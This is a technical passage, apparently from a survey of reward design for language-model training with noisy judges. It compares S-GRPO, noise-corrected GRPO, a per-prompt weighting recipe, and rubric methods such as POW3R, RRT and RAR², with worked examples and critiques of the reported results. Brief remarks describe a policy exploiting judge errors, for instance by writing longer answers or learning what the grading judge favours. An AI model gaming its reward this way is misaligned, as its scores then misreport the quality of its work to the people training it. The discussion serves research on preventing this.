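These weights are for comparing prompts. Combining several judges' ratings of one answer requires a different formula, which *AGORA* (2026) derives for standardized ratings. If a judge's ratings have correlation ρ with true quality, the best weight is proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ²), so a judge with ρ = 0.9 gets seven times the weight of one with ρ = 0.5. If the same two judges graded different prompts, least squares would weight their standardized scores by 0.9 and 0.5, a ratio of only 1.8. The ratio is smaller because the weaker judge's score is then the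 only one the trainer has for that prompt, whereas it adds little when a better judge has graded the same answer.

### How far to believe a lone pass

The formula needs p, but one group of eight verdicts gives a poor estimate of it. An estimate of difficulty helps by serving as a prior, which is what the trainer believed about p before seeing the group.

Suppose the policy either cannot solve a prompt at all or solves it a quarter of the time, and the judge again has t = 0.9 and f = 0.1. One answer in eight passes. This happens in 38% of groups if the prompt is unsolvable and in 20% if p = 0.25. In the solvable case, a passed answer is correct 75% of the time. The chance that this particular pass is correct then depends heavily on the prior:

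| Prior chance that the prompt is solvable | Chance after seeing one pass in eight | Chance that the passed answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 4% |
| 50% | 34% | 26% |
| 90% | 82% | 62% |

The judge and the verdicts are the same in all three rows. An IRT model can supply the prior through the prompt curve, p = σ(a(θ − b)), if it is fitted to trusted grades or the fit accounts for f. Fitting it to the judge's raw passes without accounting for f would make many unsolvable prompts appear solvable, so the prior would support the false passes it is supposed to help identify.

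### S-GRPO

Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025) added a least-squares weight to GRPO in *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting*. Their method, stable group-relative policy optimization (S-GRPO), is meant to handle cases where a policy reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning, or the wrong answer despite sound reasoning. They model both as random flips of the reward, with the same probability ε in each direction. In the notation used here, t = 1 − ε, f = ε and J = 1 − 2ε.

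The method estimates the true success rate from the current group alone, as p̂ = (m̂ − ε) / (1 − 2ε), and clips it to lie between 0 and 1. It then looks for the weight that brings GRPO's SD-normalized advantage closest to the one that error-free rewards would give. Both advantages have a variance of 1, so the expected squared gap is w² − 2w·(their correlation) + 1, and the best weight is the correlation itself:

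w = (1 − 2ε) · √(p̂(1 − p̂)) / √(m̂(1 − m̂))

This is the attenuation factor α from earlier, with estimates in place of the true rates. It differs from the previous weight only because the target is different. S-GRPO aims at advantages that a perfect judge and SD normalization would produce, so it keeps some of GRPO's emphasis on hard and easy prompts. For groups of eight:

| Passes out of 8 | Weight, ε = 0.1 | Advantage of a pass, ε = 0.1 | Weight, ε = 0.15 | Advantage of a pass, ε = 0.15 |
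|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 1.11 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 1.25 | 0.57 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The weights for five, six and seven passes mirror those for three, two and one. With ε = 0.1, a lone pass still gets a larger advantage than a pass in an evenly split group, but its advantage is 1.11, much less than the 2.65 it gets under GRPO.

The zeros come from a cut-off. If the pass rate is no higher than ε, flips alone could account for all the passes, so p̂ and the weight are both zero. With 16 answers and ε = 0.2, S-GRPO gives zero weight to any group with three or fewer passes, or with 13 or more.

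The weight depends only on the number of passes and ε, so a lone pass gets a weight of 0.42 whether the policy usually solves the prompt or has never solved it. Assuming equal flip rates can also mislead. AceMath-7B-RM, the severe reward model described earlier, has a false-pass rate of 2.0% and a false-fail rate of 39.2%, which average about 20%. With ε = 0.2, S-GRPO would discard every lone pass in a group of eight, although 81% of this model's passes are correct on a prompt with p = 0.125.

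Shen and colleagues tested the method on mathematics problems by randomly flipping rewards during the first 100 training steps. With 10% flipped, GRPO learned much more slowly than S-GRPO. With 20% flipped, GRPO showed no meaningful learning, while S-GRPO continued to improve. Such a complete failure is unusual. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, GRPO kept well over half of its improvement with 30% of verdicts flipped, and a J of 0.6 should only slow learning. The result supports using S-GRPO to speed up early learning, but it is weak evidence about final performance after longer training.

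They also trained three models without adding noise, on 8,500 problems from the MATH dataset. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | S-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 46.3% | 47.3% | 49.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.3% | 7.6% (from earlier work) | 9.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.5% | 53.5% (from earlier work) | 56.0% |

S-GRPO has the best average in every row, but its noise model may not be the reason, since giving more weight to evenly split groups might help for reasons unrelated to noise. The researchers assumed ε instead of measuring it, and used the values that worked best, 0.10 for the largest model and 0.15 for the other two. Each score averages a run's three best checkpoints, so the published error margins do not cover variation between runs. The benchmarks also count correct final answers, as the training reward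 did, so a higher score doesn't show that the policy's reasoning contains fewer mistakes.

### Noise-corrected GRPO

El Mansouri and colleagues took the other approach and tried to restore the update that a perfect judge would have produced. They start by replacing each verdict with the debiased reward

r̂ = (r − f) / J

For t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, a pass becomes 1.125 and a fail −0.125. On average, a correct answer then earns 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1 and an incorrect one earns 0, matching their true rewards.

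SD normalization cancels this correction. If one answer in eight passes, the correction raises that answer's centred reward from 0.875 to 1.094, but it also raises the SD in the same proportion, so the advantage is still 2.65.

The method therefore changes the divisor too. The SD of the observed rewards includes judge noise, so the researchers subtract an estimate of that noise from the variance:

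Z = Var(r̂) − [p̂·t(1 − t) + (1 − p̂)·f(1 − f)] / J²

Here p̂ is the group's mean debiased reward, and Var(r̂) uses G − 1 in its denominator. On average, Z equals p(1 − p), the variance that a perfect judge's rewards would have. The trainer divides each debiased reward's difference from p̂ by √Z. In the group with one pass, Var(r̂) is 0.195, the noise term is 0.141 and Z is 0.055, so the pass's advantage rises to 1.094 / 0.234 = +4.68. In an evenly split group, a pass has an advantage of +1.13.

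S-GRPO multiplies GRPO's advantages by the attenuation factor α, while the variance repair in effect divides them by it. At p = 0.01, S-GRPO multiplies the advantages by 0.26 and the variance repair multiplies them by 3.9, although both methods follow from the same noise model. S-GRPO limits noise but makes the average update smaller, while the variance repair restores the average size of the update but also enlarges the noise.

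The repair can also fail in small groups. With the language-model judge on MATH-500 (t = 0.838, f = 0.336), Z is negative for any group of eight with one or two passes. The algorithm then replaces Z with a small positive constant, and if that constant is very small, dividing by its square root would produce very large advantages.

### Estimating the rates, and the results

To estimate t and f, El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the training data. They corrupted half of its correct answers, by changing numbers in solutions or adding bugs to programs, and counted the reward model's mistakes. This gave 747 correct and 747 incorrect answers for GSM8K. Their error bound puts the estimate of J within about 0.11 of the true value with 95% confidence. The sampling error is probably smaller, around 0.05, but artificial mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than the policy's own.

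In their first experiments, they flipped correct rewards at known rates and trained without SD division. The corrected run beat the uncorrected one in all 16 comparisons, across five models and two mathematics datasets. For example, with f = 0.3 and t = 0.6, the correction raised Qwen3-4B's score on the MATH dataset from 24.9% to 31.6%. Training with correct rewards gave 52.2%.

They then used real reward models as graders on GSM8K:

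| Policy | Grader | SD division | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | No | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B-RM | No | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | No | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B-RM | No | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | Yes, with repair | 76.5% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B-RM | Yes, with repair | 72.4% | 75.2% |

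On programming problems, with the very lenient RM-Mistral-7B as the grader, scores rose less, from 9.0% to 10.5% for Qwen3-0.6B and from 8.55% to 8.68% for Llama-3.2-1B.

The gains are consistent, but they may not come from removing noise. The experiments use one pair of error rates for all prompts. Without SD division, subtracting the group mean cancels f, so the correction is identical to multiplying the uncorrected rewards, and therefore every advantage, by the constant 1/J. The optimizer, AdamW, largely compensates for the overall size of the gradient, so the correction mainly weakens the penalty for moving away from the reference model, compared with the reward. A better-tuned penalty in the uncorrected runs might have produced the same gains.

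This explanation fits the Llama-3.2-1B result well. With f = 0.1 and t = 0.8, the corrected model reached 71.0%, compared with 65.7% for the model trained on correct rewards. Removing noise cannot explain an improvement over a model trained without noise. The researchers suggest that the correction acts as regularization. A run with correct rewards and a weaker penalty would help settle whether it does.

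In the runs with SD division, the researchers also tried debiasing the reward without the variance repair. By their own argument, this leaves the advantages unchanged, so apart from small details of implementation, the algorithm was the same with and without debiasing. Accuracy nevertheless fell from 76.5% to 72.8% with one reward model and rose from 72.4% to 73.1% with the other. The researchers read the fall as a sign that the repair is necessary, but the 3.7-point gap suggests that single runs vary by chance by more than the repair's gains of 2.6 and 2.8 points.

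The main experiments omitted GRPO's usual clipping, which helped about as much as the correction in a 50-step test with Llama-3.2-1B, f = 0.1 and t = 0.8. Clipping alone raised accuracy from 51.3% to 57.0%, the correction alone raised it to 58.0%, and the two together raised it to 61.0%.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, developed two corrections. The backward correction debiases the reward and needs both error rates. The forward correction reweights the terms of the gradient and needs only the rate of false fails, which a small language model can estimate during training by rechecking answers that a rule-based checker rejected. According to Gupta and Joshi, rechecking about 10% of the rejections is enough. They report a score of 31.2 with the forward correction and 20.4 without it when the checker's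 false fails depended on the answer's format. With real verifiers, they report gains of only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

Gupta and Joshi also found that the forward correction did not help when the wrong labels came from the model's own mistakes, even with the true error rates. All of these methods assume that the judge's errors are random once we know whether the answer is correct. If the judge and the policy share a misconception, the false passes favour one particular wrong answer, and rescaling the advantages cannot turn the update away from it.

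### A recipe for weights that vary by prompt

El Mansouri and colleagues leave error rates for individual prompts, or for bands of difficulty, to future work. The estimates from the last two sections are enough to sketch such a method:

1. Sort the prompts into bands by subject, answer format or trusted difficulty. Estimate t and f for each band from reference labels on the current policy's answers.
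2. Give each prompt a prior success rate p₀ from an IRT fit or its own history, and decide how many answers n₀ that prior is worth. Convert it to an expected pass rate, m₀ = f + J·p₀.
3. Sample G answers, collect the verdicts and count the passes, s. Update the pass rate to m = (n₀·m₀ + s) / (n₀ + G).
4. Convert back to a success rate, p = (m − f) / J, clipped to lie between 0 and 1.
5. Compute w = J·p(1 − p) / (m(1 − m)) and give each answer the advantage w(r − m̂), without dividing by the SD.
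6. Since the weights make the advantages smaller overall, choose a single constant to scale them back up and keep it for the whole run. Rescaling each batch separately would undo the weighting whenever a batch contained mostly badly judged prompts.
7. Discount old verdicts as the policy changes, and collect new reference labels from time to time.

An example batch has three prompts with eight answers each, and priors that count as much as 16 answers. The judge is fairly good at geometry (t = 0.9, f = 0.1) but poor at contract law (t = 0.6, f = 0.4).

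| | Familiar geometry problem | Hard geometry problem | Contract-law question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior success rate p₀ | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Expected pass rate m₀ | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Passes out of 8 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Updated pass rate m | 0.375 | 0.135 | 0.50 |
| Updated success rate p | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Weight w | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Advantage of a pass | +0.67 | +0.25 | +0.10 |
| Advantage of a fail | −0.10 | −0.04 | −0.10 |
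| Share of total squared advantage | 77% | 11% | 12% |
| Share under GRPO | 33% | 33% | 33% |

GRPO gives the single passing answer the same advantage on both geometry problems. The recipe gives it 2.7 times as much on the familiar problem as on the other, because the prior makes a real success there more plausible. The contract-law question has an even split of passes and fails, which S-GRPO weights most heavily, but the recipe gives it the lowest weight because the judge's verdicts on that subject are close to guesses.

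A trainer who wants to keep SD normalization's emphasis on hard and easy prompts can instead multiply GRPO's advantages by α in step 5. The three factors would then be 0.78, 0.48 and 0.20.

No published training run appears to have tested weights of this kind using error rates that differ between prompts or bands. Among the closest methods, S-GRPO varies the weight with the number of passes but assumes a single flip rate, and *RAR^2* estimates reliability for individual rubric criteria rather than for prompts or bands.

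Budianu and Bejar tried two weights that depend on the pass rate, both combined with mean division. One of them raised single-answer accuracy on number puzzles when 10% of rewards were flipped. Early in training, it multiplied each group's contribution by (K/4)⁴, capped at 1, where K is the number of passes out of 16. A group with one pass got a weight of 0.004 and a group with three got 0.32. The threshold for full weight then fell in stages from four passes to one, so the hard prompts returned later. With correct rewards, the weighting lowered accuracy only slightly, from 51.3% to 51.0%.

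Their other weight is closer to the recipe. It compared a running average of each prompt's pass rate with the rate that false passes alone would produce, and reduced the prompt's weight if the average was not clearly higher. They tested it only on the toy problem, where it lowered accuracy from 45.5% to 35.3% with 10% of verdicts flipped and from 66.5% to 61.9% with none flipped. The students concluded that it reduced the weight of prompts that were hard but solvable.

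### What the weights cost

That failure points to the main drawback of these weights. Rare successes look like judge errors, so any weight that suppresses judge errors also suppresses rare successes. With ε = 0.15 and groups of eight, S-GRPO gives no weight to a group with exactly one pass. If the judge is perfect and the policy solves a prompt 5% of the time, 83% of the groups that contain a correct answer have exactly one, and the policy learns nothing from them. A prompt with almost no weight can also stay that way, because the policy may never improve on it enough to raise its weight.

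Least squares probably suppresses these prompts too strongly. It finds the best weight for a single verdict, but training averages over many answers and steps. This averaging reduces random errors but does not restore the signal lost to a low weight. A prompt's weight should therefore be closer to 1 the more often the trainer returns to it.

Weights that depend on p, like SD division, change the training objective. The table uses t = 0.9, f = 0.1 and known success rates. The second column gives the noise variance at p = 0.01 relative to p = 0.5, and the third is for equal numbers of prompts at p = 0.5, 0.05 and 0.01. The last column gives the value of raising a prompt's success rate from 0.01 to 0.02, relative to raising it from 0.50 to 0.51.

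| Method | Noise ratio | Signal share of the batch | Relative value of progress on the hard prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least-squares weight | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| S-GRPO | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Dr. GRPO, corrected or not | 1 | 0.42 | 1 |
| GRPO | 2.6 | 0.32 | 1.6 |
| Noise-corrected GRPO | 25 | 0.14 | 4.2 |

The methods fall in the same order in every column, though some columns reverse it. The least-squares weight gives the cleanest updates, largely because it almost stops training on hard prompts. At the other end of the order, noise-corrected GRPO recovers the full emphasis that GRPO would place on hard prompts with a perfect judge, but most of the variance in its updates is noise. Methods designed to favour hard prompts counteract the least-squares weight, so combining the two would cancel much of the effect of both.

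Errors in the estimated rates carry over into the weights. Suppose the trainer uses f = 0.1 when the true value is 0.15. An unsolvable prompt then has a pass rate of 0.15, from which the trainer estimates a success rate of 0.06 and computes a weight of 0.37, when the weight should be zero. If the true value of f is 0.05, a prompt with p = 0.05 has a pass rate of 0.09. The trainer treats all of those passes as judge errors and sets the weight to zero, although about half of them are correct.

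If all prompts share one pair of rates and there is no SD division, an error in J only rescales the whole update. If each band has its own rates, an error in J shifts influence between bands, so each band needs enough labels of its own. Estimating J to within 20% with 95% confidence takes 343 correct and 343 incorrect labelled answers if J is 0.8, and 877 of each if J is 0.5, according to El Mansouri and colleagues' bound.

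Checking the passes with a second judge may be a better use of the computation. Budianu and Bejar considered counting an answer as correct only if both judges pass it. In their test on recorded answers, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the second judge passed about 25% of the incorrect answers and failed about 6% of the correct ones. If its errors are independent of the first judge's, the combined judge has f = 0.026 and t = 0.85, and the least-squares weight at p = 0.01 rises from 0.08 to 0.25. When they replayed recorded answers with 10% of verdicts flipped, the second check cut the share of gradient weight on false passes from 30.8% to 12.4%, but they did not train a policy with it.

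The second judge only has to read the answers that the first one passed, which is about one in nine of all answers at p = 0.01. Unlike a lower weight, its verdict can separate a rare success from a false pass, as long as the two judges don't make the same mistakes.

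## Using item response and reliability models in rubric rewards

Item response and reliability models have already reached GRPO training one level below the prompt, on the individual criteria of a rubric. The plain rubric reward, which *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes, is the weighted share of criteria that an answer passes:

R = Σ wⱼvⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here vⱼ is 1 if the judge passes the answer on criterion j and 0 if not, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight, which the rubric's author usually sets. If all eight answers pass a criterion, or all eight fail it, the criterion adds the same amount to every reward. The trainer removes that amount when it subtracts the group mean, so only criteria with mixed verdicts affect the update.

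### Rewarding contrast between answers

*Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how many criteria have mixed verdicts, meaning that some answers in a group pass and others fail. The study sampled groups of answers to 1,300 prompts from two models that had not yet trained on the rubrics. On 17–26% of the criteria, every answer in the group passed, and on another 20–33%, every answer failed. The weights assigned to the criteria were essentially uncorrelated with how much the verdicts varied, so about half of the total weight went to criteria that gave the policy no training signal at that point.

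Their method, policy-aware rubric reward (POW3R), moves weight towards criteria that separate the answers. After each pass through the training set, it computes the SD of each criterion's verdicts and divides it by the average SD in the same category of criteria, such as factual accuracy or style. It then blends this ratio with 1, limits how far the result can be from 1, and averages it with the criterion's previous factor to get a new factor, which multiplies the rubric author's weight.

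Suppose a category has three equally weighted criteria with pass rates of 0.5, 0.125 and 1. Their SDs are 0.5, 0.33 and 0, with an average of 0.28. Dividing each SD by this average gives ratios of 1.81, 1.19 and 0, and averaging each ratio with 1 gives factors of 1.40, 1.10 and 0.50. The criteria's shares of the weight change from a third each to 47%, 37% and 17%.

Most of that shift makes no difference to GRPO. The third criterion already had no influence on the advantages, and SD normalization cancels any increase that applies equally to the other two. The shift matters only because the first criterion now counts 1.28 times as much as the second. (When there are several categories, POW3R also gives the live criteria more influence in categories where most criteria are unanimous.) Tyagi and colleagues report that the spread of rewards before normalization grew by 25–37%, but a wider spread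 alone has no effect after normalization.

POW3R nevertheless beat the alternatives, including the plain weighted sum, in 24 of 30 comparisons across text and image tasks, and needed 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps to reach the same performance.

A related method, discriminative variance weighting (DIVA), ignores the author's weights and uses the variance of the verdicts plus a small constant as the weight. Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) report in *Check Your Work* that it raised Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 11.8%.

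Both methods treat variation in the verdicts as a sign that a criterion is informative, but with one verdict per answer, the variation could equally be judge noise. If the judge grades a criterion at random, passing each answer with probability 0.5, the verdicts have a variance of 0.25, the largest possible. Suppose a rubric has one such criterion and another that the judge always grades correctly. If one answer in eight satisfies the second criterion, its variance is 0.11. With equal weights, the random criterion accounts for 70% of the reward variance. Its share rises to 84% with weights proportional to the SD, as in POW3R at full strength, and to 92% with DIVA's weights. POW3R's averaging over time does not help, because the random criterion shows high contrast every time.

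### Rubric Response Theory

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* replaces the weighted sum with a judge curve for each criterion. The method, Rubric Response Theory (RRT), assumes that each answer has a single quality q with respect to the rubric, and that

P(the answer passes criterion j) = Φ(aⱼ(q − bⱼ))

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution and each criterion has its own difficulty b and discrimination a. RRT starts from a standard normal prior for q and finds the value that best explains all of an answer's verdicts together. That value is the answer's reward, and GRPO then normalizes it within the group as usual.

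Suppose a rubric for medical advice has three criteria, each with a = 1. The answer should name a rare drug interaction (b = 2), advise seeing a doctor (b = 0) and list the common side effects (b = 0).

Answer A passes the two ordinary criteria and fails the hard one. If its quality were 0, the probability of those verdicts would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.24. If its quality were 1.5, the probability would be 0.93 × 0.93 × 0.69 = 0.60, but under the prior, a quality of 1.5 is only 0.32 times as likely as a quality of 0. Multiplying the probability by this prior weight gives 0.20. The product is highest at q = 0.67, where it is 0.41, so A's reward is 0.67.

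Answer B passes only the hard criterion and gets a reward of 0.24. The next table shows how the two rewards change with the difficulty of that criterion.

| Difficulty b of the drug-interaction criterion | Reward of A (passes the other two) | Reward of B (passes only this one) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | −0.28 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

With one point per criterion, A would score two and B one in every row. Under RRT, B's score approaches A's as the criterion B passes gets harder, and exceeds it at b = 4. That difficulty is extreme, since an answer of average quality would pass the criterion about three times in 100,000. In practice, difficulty mainly breaks ties. With a = 1 for every criterion, RRT separated 83% of the pairs of answers with equal pass counts in a medical dataset and 39% in a science dataset, and never reversed the order of a pair with unequal counts.

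If the logistic curve σ from the earlier sections replaced Φ, the ranking of answers would depend only on the sum of a over the criteria they pass, as in Birnbaum's scoring rule, and not on difficulty.

The extra credit for hard criteria also increases the effect of the judge's false passes on them. If an answer meets none of the three criteria, its reward is −0.77. One false pass on an ordinary criterion raises the reward by 0.75, and one on the hard criterion (b = 2) raises it by 1.01. The two-parameter curve has no lower asymptote to account for false passes, so RRT treats a surprising pass as strong evidence of quality, although it may be the verdict most likely to be wrong.

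The researchers tried adding lower and upper limits to the two-parameter model's curve, which made it a four-parameter model. They measured how well each model separated passes from fails by the probability that a random pass gets a higher prediction than a random fail. This was 0.871 for the two-parameter model and 0.866 for the four-parameter model. But the test compares predictions with the judge's own verdicts, so it can't show which of those verdicts were mistakes.

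### Where the parameters come from

Most rubrics are specific to one prompt, so there is no large history of verdicts from which to fit a and b. RRT predicts them from text. A frozen embedding model turns the prompt and the criterion into numbers, and two small networks turn these into a and b. The researchers first fit the networks to verdicts on training prompts. During training, each step has two parts:

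1. With a and b fixed, infer the quality of every answer from its verdicts. These are the rewards.
2. With the qualities fixed, adjust the networks slightly so that the predicted pass probabilities fit the verdicts better. A penalty pulls each a towards 1.

This is a form of expectation maximization, a standard way to fit a model with hidden quantities. It takes less than three seconds per training step and lets the predicted difficulty of a criterion fall as the policy learns to meet it.

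The predictions are useful but rough. Predicted difficulty had a rank correlation of 0.38 to 0.48 with how often answers failed each criterion. The discrimination estimates added very little. When the researchers hid one verdict and predicted it from the answer's other verdicts, the full model scored 0.795 on the same measure, and a version with discrimination fixed at a = 1 for every criterion scored 0.794.

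Those scores mostly reflect knowing which criteria are hard. When the researchers predicted which answers would pass, taking one criterion at a time, RRT, the version with a = 1 and the plain share of other criteria passed all scored 0.658. The item response model was no better by this test than counting passes at picking out the better answers, which is what GRPO needs.

### Training results

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B on two science datasets, one medical dataset and one dataset with human-written rubrics in five fields. The policy generated eight answers per prompt, and GPT-5.5 judged each criterion once. The table shows the share of available points, averaged over the four datasets.

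| Reward | Share of points |
|---|---|
| Before training | 70.0% |
| Plain rubric reward | 73.8% |
| DIVA | 73.1% |
| POW3R | 74.7% |
| RRT, a = 1 and b from observed pass rates | 73.8–73.9% |
| RRT, a and b predicted from text and then frozen | 75.2% |
| RRT, a and b updated during training | 75.5% |

RRT beats the plain reward by 1.7 points. The method in the fifth row uses the same curve and infers quality the same way, but does no better than the plain reward, so RRT's gain here appeared only with the parameters predicted from text. On the medical dataset and one of the science datasets, RRT beat the plain reward by 2.8 to 5.6 points on every group of criteria that the untrained policy failed at least a quarter of the time.

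The other two policies did not show a similar gain. Qwen3.5-2B passed 59.2% of criteria when trained with RRT and 59.4% with the plain reward, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct passed 53.8% and 53.7%, respectively. RRT's average lead across the three policies is about half a point. Each condition had one training run, and the published confidence intervals cover variation between prompts but not between runs, so the 1.7-point gain could be a real benefit for one model or partly due to chance.

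As a side effect, RRT produced shorter answers than the plain reward in all 12 combinations of dataset and policy. On Qwen3.5-2B, the typical answer grew by 22% during training with RRT and by 134% with the plain reward. This suggests that RRT gave the policy less incentive to satisfy more criteria by writing longer answers, though the study doesn't establish the cause.

The claim that RRT reduces judging is better supported. RRT can have the judge grade criteria one at a time, choosing the next criterion that provides the most total Fisher information about the answers in the group. For four answers with estimated qualities of −1, 0, 0 and 1, a criterion with a = 1 and b = 0 provides 2.15 units of information, and one with a = 1 and b = 2 provides 0.72. After the judge grades a criterion, RRT updates the quality estimates and chooses again.

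When the judge graded half of the criteria in this way, Qwen3.5-4B's scores stayed within 0.1 points of those from the plain reward with all criteria graded. Judge requests fell by 49% and total training time per step by 24–29% on the two datasets where the researchers measured them. Choosing half of the criteria at random lowered scores with the plain reward by about two points.

### Corrupted verdicts

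The same paper has the most direct test of how these rewards respond to judge errors. The researchers flipped some of the recorded verdicts, computed the advantages, and compared them with the advantages computed from the share of criteria passed under the original verdicts. A similarity of 100% means the update direction is unchanged. For this test, they fitted a and b to the corrupted verdicts of each rubric, using 48 answers per prompt.

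The first results are for random flips in a fixed 30% of the criteria, at a corruption level of 0.20.

| Dataset | Share of criteria passed | POW3R | DIVA | RRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 49.7% | 44.1% | 38.8% | 55.7% |
| Science (RubricHub) | 43.4% | 38.8% | 32.5% | 50.4% |
| Science (*Rubrics as Rewards*) | 35.3% | 27.1% | 23.6% | 39.5% |
| Human-written rubrics | 36.1% | 32.8% | 25.7% | 39.1% |

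DIVA did worst and POW3R second worst in every row, as the coin-toss example predicts. Random flips make a criterion's verdicts more varied, so both methods give it more weight. RRT compares each criterion with the others. If answers that do well on the rest of the rubric are no more likely to pass a criterion, its fitted discrimination falls, and so does its effect on the reward.

This protection depends on where the errors fall. The next table gives RRT's average lead over the plain share of criteria passed, across datasets and policies, with the expected number of errors held fixed.

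| Where the errors fall | RRT's lead in similarity |
|---|---|
| Random flips in 30% of the criteria | +5.1 points |
| Criteria with the lowest discrimination, judging by their text | +2.0 |
| Criteria with hedging words | +1.4 |
| False passes on any criterion | +0.7 |
| Random flips on any criterion | −0.8 |
| False passes on longer answers | −1.2 |

If every criterion is equally noisy, there are no cleaner ones for RRT to weight more heavily, and estimating extra parameters only adds error. False passes on longer answers are worse because they affect many criteria at once, so long answers score well across the whole rubric, just as high-quality answers would. A policy can exploit this error by writing longer answers, so RRT's weakest result is on one of the errors that matter most in training.

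These tests flipped recorded verdicts but did not train a policy on them. They also used parameters fitted to 48 answers per prompt, whereas the training runs had eight answers per prompt and used parameters predicted from text. It is still unknown whether the text-based version is equally robust.

RRT's reward also leaves out the rubric author's weights. A criterion's influence depends on its difficulty and on how closely it tracks the shared quality. A criterion such as "does not recommend a dangerous dose" may have little to do with how complete or clear an answer is. Its discrimination would then be low even if the judge never made a mistake on it, and the policy would learn less about avoiding dangerous doses. As with whole prompts, low discrimination does not by itself show that the judge is noisy.

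### RAR² and repeated verdicts

Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask the judge for several verdicts on the same answer and criterion, which shows directly how much of the contrast is noise. Their method, reliability-aware rubrics as rewards (RAR²), collects five verdicts on each of 16 answers per prompt, so every criterion takes 80 judge calls.

The statistical model treats each criterion separately. Answer i has a probability qᵢ of passing each time the judge grades it. These probabilities vary between answers according to a Beta distribution, and the number of passes out of K verdicts is binomial given qᵢ, which makes the counts beta-binomial. The model has two parameters, the average pass rate and the intraclass correlation (ICC) from earlier, which measures how far verdicts on the same answer agree. The reliability of an answer's average verdict is

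ρ = K·ICC / (1 + (K − 1)·ICC)

Reliability is the share of the variance in the average verdicts that comes from stable differences between answers. With five verdicts per answer, an ICC of 0.1 gives a reliability of 0.5 / 1.4 = 0.36, and an ICC of 0.3 gives 1.5 / 2.2 = 0.68. Reliability reaches one half at an ICC of 1/6.

To see what the repeats add, take three criteria with four answers each and five verdicts per answer.

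| Criterion | Passes out of 5 for each answer | Overall pass rate | Estimated ICC | Reliability of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 5, 5, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Somewhat noisy | 4, 4, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Random | 3, 2, 3, 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

For the middle row, the variance of repeated verdicts on one answer is 0.20, so an average of five has a noise variance of 0.04. The four averages have a variance of 0.12. Subtracting the noise leaves 0.08 for real differences, which is 0.08 / 0.12 = 0.67 of the variance. With a single verdict per answer, all three criteria would have the same expected pass rate, and contrast alone would not distinguish them.

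Because point estimates of a criterion's reliability are unstable in small groups, RAR² computes the probability, given the verdicts, that the reliability is at least one half. If this probability is below 0.55, RAR² drops the criterion for the whole group. The remaining criteria keep their original relative weights.

Several safeguards keep a criterion regardless of this probability:

- Complete verdicts have arrived for fewer than three answers, or the evidence is insufficient for another reason.
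- The criterion has a weight of 8 or more, positive or negative, which marks it as too important to drop.
- Dropping every unreliable criterion would leave no positive weight, in which case RAR² restores the whole rubric.

Without the first safeguard, RAR² would drop criteria for which it had no data, because the prior for the ICC favours low values. The prior probability that reliability reaches one half is (5/6)⁴ = 0.48, slightly below the threshold. The second safeguard keeps heavily weighted criteria in the reward however erratic the judge is.

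### What RAR² gained

Yin and colleagues trained two policies on medical conversations (HealthBench), finance and law tasks (PRBench), and a smaller set of tasks from five professions, using gpt-oss-120b as the judge. The table gives average scores over five test sets, with three runs per method.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rubric reward | 30.62% | 43.85% |
| POW3R | 32.10% | 45.61% |
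| RAR² | 33.71% | 47.51% |

RAR² gained 3.09 and 3.66 points over the plain reward. The plain reward also averaged five verdicts per criterion, so the gain does not come from averaging. POW3R came second, so favouring contrast seems to help on balance even with a noisy judge, and removing the unreliable contrast helps more.

The same judge model graded the test answers, so a policy could score well by learning which answers that judge scores highly. A blind comparison by experts counts against that explanation. The experts preferred the RAR² policy's answers to the plain-reward policy's on 72 of 100 HealthBench questions and 79 of 100 PRBench questions. They preferred the plain-reward policy's answers on 9 and 18, respectively. This is the strongest evidence for the method, though it compares only the 4B policies.

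During training on HealthBench, more than 40% of the criteria were unstable, meaning roughly that the judge contradicted itself on over a quarter of the answers. In the RRT study, by contrast, GPT-5.5 departed from its majority verdict only 1.3% of the time. The judges, criteria and measures all differ, but the gap suggests that a trainer should measure a judge's consistency before collecting five verdicts each time. Strong models also differ in consistency. When three judges each graded the same 100 answers four times, GPT-6 Astra gave 76 of them the same total score every time, while DeepSeek 4.1 Flash did so for only 40.

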